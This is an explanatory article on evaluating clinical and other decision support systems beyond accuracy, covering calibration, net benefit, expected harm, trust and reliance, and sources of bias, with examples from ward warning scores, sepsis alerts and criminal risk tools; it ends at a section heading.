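# Evaluating decision support systems for human experts: risk, trust and bias alongside accuracy

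## What decision support systems do, and why accuracy is not enough

A decision support system is software that gives predictions or recommendations to a person, who makes the final decision. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients who are getting worse, border agencies use them to compare travellers' faces with their documents, and public health offices use them to track epidemics. Earlier versions were called expert systems and worked mostly from fixed rules. Current ones usually learn from past cases and produce a score or a probability.

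Developers tend to judge these systems by technical performance, above all by how often the predictions are right. Any evaluation should include accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure how people use the predictions or how much harm the errors cause. A nurse may ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one. A rare kind of error may do more harm than many common ones, and the errors may mainly affect one group of patients.

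### The parts of a supported decision

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate. One decision support system, a warning score called eCARTv5, predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 97 items from the patient's record, including breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, and recalculates the score whenever staff record something new. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) built the score from about 900,000 hospital admissions and tested it on nearly two million more at 21 US hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it for use. The authors' affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained the clearance.

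Suppose a patient is recovering from surgery and her breathing has sped up overnight. She is the *case*, and her record holds only some of the facts about her. The *system's output* is a score of 94 out of 100, just above the threshold for moderate risk. The *expert's own judgment* is the bedside nurse's view, which may draw on information the software never receives. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, note that nurses often recognize deterioration by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. The *final decision* is whether to call the rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the ward), repeat the measurements, or wait. The *outcome* is what happens to the patient over the next day.

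The recorded outcome is an imperfect measure of deterioration. If the team comes early and the patient recovers on the ward, the hospital's records will show a false alarm, although the warning may have saved her. Transfer to intensive care is also a staff decision. Churpek and colleagues could not separate the transfers that staff had expected from those they had not, so some of the events in their data may not have been deterioration of the kind a warning is meant to catch.

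Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of predictions that are right, is a poor guide here. If 5 patients in 100 deteriorate, software that never warned anybody would be right about the other 95. Researchers therefore prefer to measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen reading that preceded deterioration has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Churpek and colleagues found 0.834 for eCARTv5 on past records and 0.828 on live data, against about 0.77 for the widely used National Early Warning Score. Results varied among the three health systems pooled in the study. In the largest, the older version of eCART did slightly better than eCARTv5 on past records, 0.812 against 0.807.

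Even a good ranking may not improve patients' outcomes. Churpek and colleagues acknowledge that the score has to prompt lifesaving action and that the event has to be preventable. Trial results are mixed. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier trials of warning systems. In the CoMET trial, passively displaying each patient's risk did not improve outcomes. In the CONCERN trial, deaths fell significantly, though largely in the same setting where the developers had built the system.

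### Recommendations, probabilities and calibration

A system can give a yes/no recommendation ("call the team") or a probability ("a 9% chance of deterioration within 24 hours"). The recommendation usually comes from a probability. Somebody picks a threshold, and every case above it gets a yes.

Choosing the alert threshold involves a trade-off that the user never sees. With the eCARTv5 threshold at 93, Churpek and colleagues found that the alert picked up 51.8% of the readings that preceded deterioration, and that 9.0% of its alerts were right. Raising the threshold to 97 increased the share of correct alerts to 14.2% but reduced the share of those readings it picked up to 38.6%. No statistical method can determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one patient. In practice, hospitals may base the choice on workload rather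 than harm. The four Korean hospitals in the trial that Kim and colleagues describe set their thresholds so that staff would get about as many alerts as before, which protects staff from alarm fatigue.

Readers can also easily mistake a score for a probability. The developers of eCARTv5 scaled its output to run from 0 to 100 "for ease of interpretation", but a score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance of deterioration. About one in eleven readings at 93 or above came before deterioration, so a reader who has not seen the conversion could overestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

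If a system states probabilities, the evaluator should check their *calibration*, which is how closely they match observed frequencies. Suppose a system gives each of 50 patients a 20% chance of deteriorating. If about 10 deteriorate, the system is well calibrated at that level. If 20 do, it understates the risk by half, and a nurse who takes the number at face value will wait too long to act.

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, a system that gave every patient a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it could not distinguish one patient from another. Another system might rank patients perfectly but state every probability at twice its true value. For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues found that predicted and observed rates agreed closely at lower scores, but that observed rates exceeded predictions at higher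 scores. Understating the risk for these patients is worse than overstating it.

A probability can leave a user uncertain for two reasons. Suppose that 9 in 100 readings at a given score come before deterioration. Someone who knew that frequency exactly still could not say which nine, and more past cases would not help. This uncertainty comes from chance, or at least from chance relative to what the hospital measures, since a new blood test might separate some of the nine from the rest. The second reason is a lack of data about the frequency itself. It may really be 5 in 100, or 20, with too few similar patients in the system's data for anyone to know. Collecting more cases reduces this second kind of uncertainty.

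The eCARTv5 results contain an example of the second kind. The 95% confidence interval for discrimination (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) ran from 0.833 to 0.834 for white patients, who had 1.38 million admissions, and from 0.854 to 0.870 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who had 2,496. A percentage shown without an interval looks the same in both cases. *Risk, Trust, and Bias* (Lai, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) recommends single probabilities where data are plentiful and probability intervals where data on some variables are scarce.

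### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In ordinary speech, "trust" covers both what people believe about a system and what they do with it, but an evaluator needs three separate terms. *Trust* is the user's estimate of the probability that the system is right. *Trustworthiness* is the actual probability that it is right. Lai and colleagues take these two definitions from earlier work on trust between people and between computer systems. *Reliance* is how often the user follows the system when it disagrees with the user's own judgment.

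Suppose a nurse thinks that half of all alerts at 93 or above come before deterioration, when only 9% do. Her trust (50%) is far higher than the alert's trustworthiness (9%). Neither figure measures how she responds when the alert fires, and she may let it pass because two other patients need her. A colleague who knows the 9% figure has low trust but may still show high reliance by answering every alert. She may well be right to do so, because a check takes a few minutes and a missed deterioration can be fatal.

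*Over-reliance* means following the system more often than would give the best expected result, and *under-reliance* means following it less often. Because the standard is the expected result rather than the system's accuracy, staff can under-rely on an alert that is usually wrong. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice where one's own judgment or a check would have done better, pushes people toward over-reliance. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate, pushes them toward under-reliance.

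Hospital studies seldom measure reliance in this strict sense. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*. Their system raised an alert for 2,906 admissions, and staff, who were free to do nothing, reassessed or treated 1,409 of those patients (48.4%) within 24 hours. This rate overstates reliance, because some of those patients would surely have had attention anyway. In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared three Korean hospitals before and after they introduced the same product. Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% after adjustment for differences between the patients. But the researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, did not record whether clinicians acknowledged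 or followed the alerts, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the alerts.

### Where bias can sit

*Bias* is a systematic tendency to err in one direction. Biased errors accumulate over many cases instead of cancelling out as random errors do. The term is of little use unless we say where the bias is, and it can occur in three places.

Bias in the data arises before any model exists. Churpek and colleagues mention that clinicians tend to order blood gas and lactate tests only for patients who are already deteriorating. The presence of a result therefore partly reflects a doctor's suspicion, and patients whom nobody suspected of deteriorating have no result. Bias in the model is a systematic error in its predictions, such as the underprediction at high eCARTv5 scores. Bias in the person affects the final decision. Examples include automation bias and own-race bias, which is the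 tendency to recognize faces from one's own racial group better than others and matters at border checkpoints.

These biases can add up or offset each other. If the model understates the danger at high scores and a nurse habitually discounts high scores, both errors harm the patient. A nurse who tends to exaggerate the danger might cancel the model's error by accident. Testing the model alone would not reveal either situation.

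### Where "precaution measures" come from

The idea of treating risk, trust and bias as a set comes from 2020 papers from the Biometric Technologies Laboratory at the University of Calgary, some on border checkpoints and others on epidemic surveillance. In one of the epidemic papers, *Machine Reasoning to Assess Pandemics Risks*, Lai and Yanushkevich (2020) hold that evaluators should estimate how well a system supports experts "with or without technical background" by several measures, of which technological performance is only one. They call risk, trust and bias "precaution" measures. Yanushkevich and Shmerko (2020) use nearly the same words in *On the Gap between Epidemiological Surveillance and Preparedness* and add reliability as a fourth precaution measure.

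The laboratory adopted a definition of *risk* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which risk depends on how likely an event is, in this case an error, and how much harm it would cause. Lai and colleagues explain the word "precaution" most clearly in the checkpoint paper *Risk, Trust, and Bias*, where they write that the measures become warning signs once somebody has assessed their level and found high risk, low trust or large bias. These *precaution measures* supplement information about a system's technical performance. They are different from the precautionary principle, which is a rule for making policy under uncertainty.

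The Calgary researchers Yanushkevich and Shmerko were worried about a gap between what models produce and what decision-makers can use. During the COVID-19 outbreak, forecasts of infections and deaths from epidemic models went straight to officials. According to Yanushkevich and Shmerko, those forecasts did not account for how reliable the survey data or the tests were, or whether treatment and vaccines were available. Officials also had to decide on matters such as hospital capacity and the conditions under which small businesses could operate, which a model of viral spread does not include. The paper lists questions that experts would want to ask and could not answer from a curve of predicted deaths: how close health care resources are to collapse, whether the collected data are reliable, and what biases to expect in data collection, in the algorithm and in the decision.

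The proposed remedy was to add a network of causes and probabilities between the model and the official that would turn the forecast into risks in each expert's field. Lai and Yanushkevich tried a version on data from an outbreak aboard a US warship.

The diagnosis is plausible, but Yanushkevich and Shmerko support it with argument and the experience of the pandemic, not with a study of how officials read forecasts. The laboratory did not test the measures on users in any of these papers. Lai and Yanushkevich calculated only risk and left trust and bias for later work. In the other checkpoint paper, *Assessing Risks of Biases in Cognitive Decision Support Systems*, Lai, Oliveira and colleagues (2020) measured the errors of a face recognition program on a database of 14,126 images. Their diagram includes the operator's bias and trust, but they state that they did not evaluate the operator's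 bias, which they would have needed to do to assess trust. Both epidemic papers define success as an expert in the field accepting the translated output, but neither reports asking an expert. The precaution measures are best taken as a reasoned list of things to examine. Experiments with real users are needed to show whether examining them leads to better decisions, and other researchers have done most of those experiments.

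### The order of work

An evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Define the decision: who makes it, about which cases, with what options, and what counts as the outcome.
2. Count each kind of error and estimate the harm it does.
3. Look for bias in the data, the model and the final decisions.
4. Compare users' trust with the system's trustworthiness, and measure reliance by recording users' judgments before and after they see the output.
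5. Where risk, trust and bias affect one another, model them together.
6. Find out how the intended users read probabilities, then choose a display and test it on them.
7. Compare the decisions and outcomes of people who have the system with those of people who do not.
8. Decide whether to deploy, and keep measuring afterwards.

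## Measuring risk: from error rates to expected harm

Measuring risk requires separate counts of missed cases and false alarms, and a judgment of how bad each one is, both of which an accuracy figure leaves out.

### Two alerts compared

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients, 50 will deteriorate. System A raises 100 alerts and catches 30 of the 50. System B raises 240 alerts and catches 45. Two policies that need no software, never alerting and alerting for everyone, serve as baselines.

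| | System A | System B | Never alert | Alert for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients caught | 30 | 45 | 0 | 50 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms | 70 | 195 | 0 | 950 |
| Stable patients left alone | 880 | 755 | 950 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| Total harm, if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 470 | 295 | 1,000 | 950 |

On accuracy, never alerting comes first and B comes a distant third. Now suppose the hospital judges one missed case to be as bad as 20 false alarms. System A's harm is 20 × 20 for the misses plus 70 for the false alarms, or 470 units. System B's is 5 × 20 plus 195, or 295. Never alerting costs 50 × 20, or 1,000. Dividing by the number of patients gives the *expected harm* per patient: 0.47, 0.295 and 1. The order of the three has reversed. (The Calgary researchers use a risk formula of the same kind for face recognition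 errors.)

B also scores worse than A on another common measure, the share of alerts that are right (19% against 30%). It still does less harm because the 15 extra patients it catches outweigh its 125 extra false alarms, about 8.3 for each extra patient. A is the better system if a miss does less harm than about 8.3 false alarms. If a miss does less harm than about 2.3 false alarms, the hospital would do better with no alerts, and if it does more harm than 151, the hospital would do better to check everyone.

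By the same division, the results Churpek and colleagues reported for eCARTv5 imply that lowering the threshold from 97 to 93 adds about 22 false alerts for each extra reading caught before deterioration. A hospital that finds this too many should keep the higher threshold.

These totals assume that staff act on every alert. Suppose alarm fatigue leads nurses to answer only a random two-thirds of B's alerts. They then catch 30 patients, miss 20 and respond to 130 false alarms. That comes to 530 units, more than A causes when nurses answer all its alerts. An evaluator who has records of the final decisions should fill in the table again, using those decisions instead of the alerts.

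### The probability at which to act

If a system outputs probabilities, the relative harm of the two errors also determines when to act. Let *p* be the probability that a patient will deteriorate. Waiting has an expected harm of 20 × *p*, because a miss has a harm of 20. Calling the team has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − *p*), because the call is a false alarm if the patient stays well. The two are equal when *p* is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the nurse should call when *p* is higher. In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss. It equals 50% only when both errors are equally bad. A similar comparison that includes the burden of checking shows when advice is worth verifying.

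Thresholds this low are normal in medicine, though they can look reckless to someone who thinks of a prediction as a verdict. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and a common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery when the estimated probability is 10% or more. That means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

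The same calculation can also be used to derive a cost ratio from a threshold. When the four Korean hospitals set their cardiac arrest alerts to match the previous number of alerts, they accepted some trade-off between misses and false alarms without having to state it.

The rule assumes that each decision is independent of the others. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, distinguish such decisions from those made under a fixed quota, such as a limited number of intensive care beds. If a response team can see only ten patients a night, it should see the ten at highest risk, whatever their probabilities. An evaluator then needs to know how many of those ten were in danger.

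### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually express the same trade-off as *net benefit*, the basis of a method called decision curve analysis that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. With *n* patients and an action threshold of *t*, the formula is:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The last term is the odds at the threshold. For a threshold of 1/21, the odds are 1/20, so 20 false alarms cancel out one correct detection.

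- System A: 30/1,000 − 70/1,000 × 1/20 = 0.0265
- System B: 45/1,000 − 195/1,000 × 1/20 = 0.03525
- Alert for everyone: 50/1,000 − 950/1,000 × 1/20 = 0.0025
- Never alert: 0

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. System B has the same net benefit as a hypothetical system that catches 35.25 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Its lead over A is equivalent to catching 8.75 more patients per 1,000 with no additional false alarms. Net benefit ranks systems in the same order as total harm whenever both calculations use the same cost ratio.

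A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) work through a hypothetical study of men with a raised blood marker for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have the aggressive kind. They stop the curve at a threshold of 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Within that range, a prediction model has a higher net benefit than the alternatives except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where giving every man a biopsy does slightly better. Readers can find their own threshold on the curve and need not agree on one.

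Why a curve rises above or falls below the two default lines is often unclear to readers. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, reduces the matter to two checks:

- A system beats treating no one if the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold.
- It beats treating everyone if the event rate among the patients it does not flag is below the threshold.

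In the example, 30% of the patients A flags deteriorate, as do 2.2% of those it doesn't flag. For B, the figures are 19% and 0.7%. With a threshold of 4.8%, both systems pass both checks. To choose between them, the evaluator also has to count how many patients each one flags. The deterioration rate among A's flagged patients is further above the threshold, but B flags 2.4 times as many patients.

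### Checking calibration

Acting at a threshold of 1/21 makes sense only if a stated risk of 5% means a true risk of about 5%. Suppose a patient's risk is 9% but the system puts it at 4%. A nurse who follows the rule will wait, with an expected harm of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 units, when the expected harm of calling was only 0.91. A model can rank patients well and still make this error. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. Discrimination would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told that his risk was 4% and would decline the biopsy.

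The main tool for checking calibration is a *reliability diagram*, also called a calibration plot. The evaluator sorts patients by stated probability into groups, usually five or ten of equal size. For each group, the diagram plots the share who had the event against the average stated probability. A well-calibrated system produces points along the diagonal, and points above the diagonal mean it understates the risk. The plot depends on where the groups begin and end, so Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve with confidence intervals.

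The diagram matters most near the action threshold, where net benefit is most sensitive to miscalibration, according to *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*. For the ward alert, an error at a stated risk of 5% changes what the nurse does, but an error at 60% probably doesn't.

Two numbers can accompany the diagram. The ratio of observed to expected events divides the number of patients who had the event by the number the system predicted, and a value above 1 means that the system understates risk overall. The *calibration slope* is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the predicted probability. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of zero, patients given 90% would have the event 75% of the time, and patients given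 10% would have it 25% of the time. Neither number can replace the diagram, because a system may overstate some risks and understate others in a way that averages out.

ADNEX is a real example of a model that ranks patients well but is poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Its discrimination (0.91) and calibration slope (0.93) were both good. But there were 23% more malignancies than the model predicted, and almost the whole calibration curve lay above the diagonal. If a miss is counted as nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should have been 10%. The threshold that did the least harm was 6%, as expected for a model that underestimates risk.

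The researchers then corrected the probabilities with a simple logistic adjustment. Every measure that always rewards correct probabilities improved, but accuracy got markedly worse. The adjusted model caught more cancers and raised more false alarms, as it should at a 10% threshold, but accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer. A team choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the unadjusted model, which was worse.

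Hoessly explains that overstated risks push low-risk patients over the threshold, which can make the system worse than treating no one. Understated risks leave high-risk patients unflagged, which can make it worse than treating everyone. Even when a system beats both defaults, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, count its miscalibration as harmful if fixing it would substantially raise net benefit. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, advise finding the cause before recalibrating. That seems wise, because an adjustment that hides a change in how a laboratory records its results will stop working when the recording changes again.

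### What to report

The most detailed recent guidance is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the work by Van Calster and colleagues. It assesses 32 measures and recommends four items as essential:

- the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the measure of discrimination used for eCARTv5
- a calibration plot
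- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, shown separately for people with and without the event

The list does not include accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues allow pairs of figures such as sensitivity (the share of events correctly flagged) and specificity (the share of non-events correctly not flagged), but only as additional description. Hoessly suggests plotting the share of correct alerts at each threshold beside the decision curve, since clinicians already know that quantity. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for a separate task, judging the quality and risk of bias of the study that produced the figures.

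Practice lags behind this advice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers. At the third, a health conference, measures of discrimination were more common. In cardiac surgery, the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* cites repeated findings that studies of machine learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

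Good figures on all four items would not prove that a system helps. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies and still discriminate well or be well calibrated after deployment. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients do badly and the prediction looks correct.

### A sepsis alert outside its development sites

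Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan, which had not supplied any of the development data, ran the first major outside test.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's discrimination (area under the curve) was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It identified only 183 patients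 with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

These counts allow a rough harm calculation. Of the patients with an alert, 12.1% had sepsis, and of those without one, 5.4% did. By Hoessly's two checks, the alert beats both alerting for every patient and alerting for none only if the action threshold lies between those figures, so a miss must count as much as about 7 to 17 false alarms. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the alert's total harm is 40,308 units, compared with 35,903 for alerting for every patient. A useful alert should do clearly less harm than working up every patient for sepsis, even though no hospital would adopt that policy.

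Part of the gap between the two sets of results came from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model built this way learns to recognize cases that clinicians have already noticed. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. Discrimination was 0.87 when they counted all predictions up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had started tests or treatment for sepsis, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A warning is meant to come early, though early prediction is harder because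 records hold less data at the start of a stay.

Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic disputed the 2021 findings on the grounds that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. The first objection is partly an admission, since it implies that a hospital could not safely use the model as delivered.

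In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It performed better than the original at every site, with discrimination between 0.82 and 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different mix of errors. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. According to Epic, 95 organizations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 still had the old one.

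Even for the new version, the result depends on what the evaluator counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports discrimination of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 for individual predictions, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one at the prediction level. If nurses have to respond to every alert, the harm table should use the prediction-level count of false alarms. Wong and colleagues found in a simulation that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts their number substantially, but most of the remaining alerts are still false.

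### Who sets the costs, and are they arbitrary?

For a biopsy, Vickers and colleagues leave the doctor and patient to discuss how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary procedure. A father of school-age children may want any dangerous cancer found, while an older man may dread the procedure more. A ward alert applies one threshold to every patient, so it can't reflect these individual preferences. Its errors also affect different people, since a miss harms the patient and a false alarm takes the nurse's time away from her other patients. An evaluator should therefore ask clinicians and patients for a range of acceptable harm ratios, preferably before anyone knows which system each ratio favours. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting 19 false alarms per cancer found at the low end and 1.5 at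 the high end.

Evidence about treatment can narrow the range. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users. Benefit and harm are equal for patients whose risk is 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. The harm caused by a miss is thus the harm that earlier action would have prevented, not the whole harm of the illness. If a response team can do little for a deteriorating patient, missing the deterioration causes little harm, even if the patient becomes very sick.

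Accuracy, like expected harm, assumes a ratio between the harms of the two errors. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy is a simple rescaling of expected harm with both errors weighted equally. In the two-alert example, choosing by accuracy means never alerting, which is the right policy only if a missed deterioration is no worse than 2.3 false alarms, and few nurses would agree with that. Critics can still reasonably object that a ratio chosen by committee makes the whole result arbitrary. Hoessly partly agrees, warning that net benefit becomes arbitrary when nobody has tied the threshold to the real harms and benefits of the action. Vickers and colleagues add that someone who cannot say whether a 40% risk is high or low cannot use the prediction to decide anything.

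Discrimination alone is also not enough for choosing a system, although experts differ in emphasis. Flores and colleagues follow the statistician David Hand, who argued that choosing a system by discrimination makes the assumed severity of each error depend on the model's own scores. Van Calster and colleagues defend discrimination as a clear measure of ranking that was never meant to reflect the harm from errors. Both views support reporting discrimination alongside other measures.

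### Errors that an average hides

An expected-harm calculation counts all misses equally unless evaluators separate them by severity. Suppose most misses delay care by a few hours and cause 20 units of harm, but a few end in a preventable death and cause 500. If one of B's five misses ends in a preventable death and none of A's 20 does, B's total rises from 295 to 775 and A becomes the safer choice.

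Errors too rare to appear in the test are harder to assess. If none of 1,000 patients suffered a certain catastrophic error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At 500 units of harm per error, that is up to 1,500 units per 1,000 patients, more than the total harm in the example. Making this bound ten times smaller requires ten times as many patients.

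An evaluator can keep this problem visible, though no formula removes it. One way is to weight cases by severity, as the assessment tool in Natali, Campagner and Cabitza's *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy* does. That tool also accounts for how confident the experts were when they labelled each case. Another way is to list each severe error next to the average and search for conditions that would produce one, such as a disconnected sensor. A hospital may also set a limit on the worst errors and keep to it even when exceeding it would reduce false alarms. Such a limit departs from minimizing expected harm, so the hospital should state that it has set one.

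### When the data are too thin for one number

Fifty deteriorating patients is a small sample, since Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 events, and more specific calculations are now available. With 50 events, the 95% confidence interval for the share that A catches is about 46% to 72%, and for B about 79% to 96%. If the false alarms stay fixed, A's total harm could be about 350 to 610 units, and B's about 240 to 410. B probably does less harm, but the ranges overlap.

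A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with different assumptions to show which ones change the decision. The cost ratio is the obvious one to vary.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Never alert | System A | System B | Alert for everyone | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 200 | 950 | Never alert |
| 5 | 250 | 170 | 220 | 950 | A |
| 10 | 500 | 270 | 245 | 950 | B |
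| 20 | 1,000 | 470 | 295 | 950 | B |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,070 | 445 | 950 | B |
| 200 | 10,000 | 4,070 | 1,195 | 950 | Alert for everyone |

If everyone consulted puts the ratio between 10 and 50, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If some say 5 and others 20, the evaluator should report that the choice depends on the ratio. For readers who want a single figure, Flores and colleagues derive a score that averages harm over only the plausible range of cost ratios. The standard alternative, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities), averages over every possible ratio, including ones no clinician would accept.

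Evaluators should also vary the event rate. Suppose another hospital has 20 deteriorating patients per 1,000 instead of 50, while each system's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate among stable patients stay the same. If a miss still counts as 20 units of harm, A's total is about 232 units and B's is about 241. A now does less harm than B, although the software and the harm assigned to each error have not changed.

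Statisticians disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. Vickers and colleagues compare choosing by net benefit to choosing between two bus routes home: a traveller should take the one that is faster on average, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. A hospital that must choose today should take the option with the lowest expected harm. If it can wait, it should look at the interval to see whether more data might change its choice, a use of intervals that Vickers and colleagues accept.

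For a single patient, uncertainty about the probability matters only if the range includes the action threshold. With a threshold of 4.8%, a nurse can act on "8% to 15%" as confidently as on an exact figure, and can wait on "1% to 3%". If the range is "2% to 9%", the right decision is unclear, and it is often sensible to learn more with a simple check, such as repeating the vital signs in half an hour.

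## Measuring bias in the data, the model and the final decision

The system that does the least harm overall can still do most of its harm to one group. Suppose System B's five missed patients all belong to a minority that makes up a tenth of the ward. The total harm would still be 295 units, but all the harm from missed cases would fall on that minority. An average over all patients can't show this, so an evaluator has to count the errors in each group separately.

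Lai and colleagues divide the analysis of bias into identification (finding out which systematic errors exist), assessment (putting them on a common scale) and operation (deciding what to do about them).

### Biased samples and stand-in labels

A model learns most about the kinds of people who appear most often in its data. The face recognition program that Lai and colleagues tested failed to recognize 12.3% of the women it should have recognized and 7.5% of the men. They attribute the gap to a database that is 64% male. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the program on equal numbers of women and men.

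A sample is also biased if the outcome is known only for some people. As McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have turned up for trial. Court records therefore show only how released defendants behaved, and a model trained on them has the least information about the people judges usually detain. Data from volunteers, such as the data from the US warship, have a similar problem.

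Removing race from the inputs does not remove its influence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, notes that age and postcode can carry some of the same information. For example, Black defendants in the US are younger on average than white defendants. Leaving out a protected trait can also create a bias. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex may overstate women's risk.

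Labels are often a bigger problem than samples. Most court tools predict arrests, because no record of all crimes exists. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the tool will overstate that group's risk, and a test against arrest records won't show it. Zilka, Butcher and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated the missing offences and added them to real arrest records. Four tools in current use gave Black people scores 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people with similar arrest records. Among people with similar estimated offending, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points. The larger figures depend on the accuracy of the estimates of unrecorded crime, but they show how much bias a test against arrest records could miss.

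Developers can sometimes choose a better label. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The first version predicted both whether someone would report the family again and whether the child would go into foster care. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's human services department, later versions stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse. Removal to foster care is a firmer sign of danger, but it is still a decision by the authorities, so any bias in past removals passes into the model.

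The label also depends on the length of follow-up. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examines COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk, a racial difference in reoffending became detectable only after about nine months.

### Error rates by group

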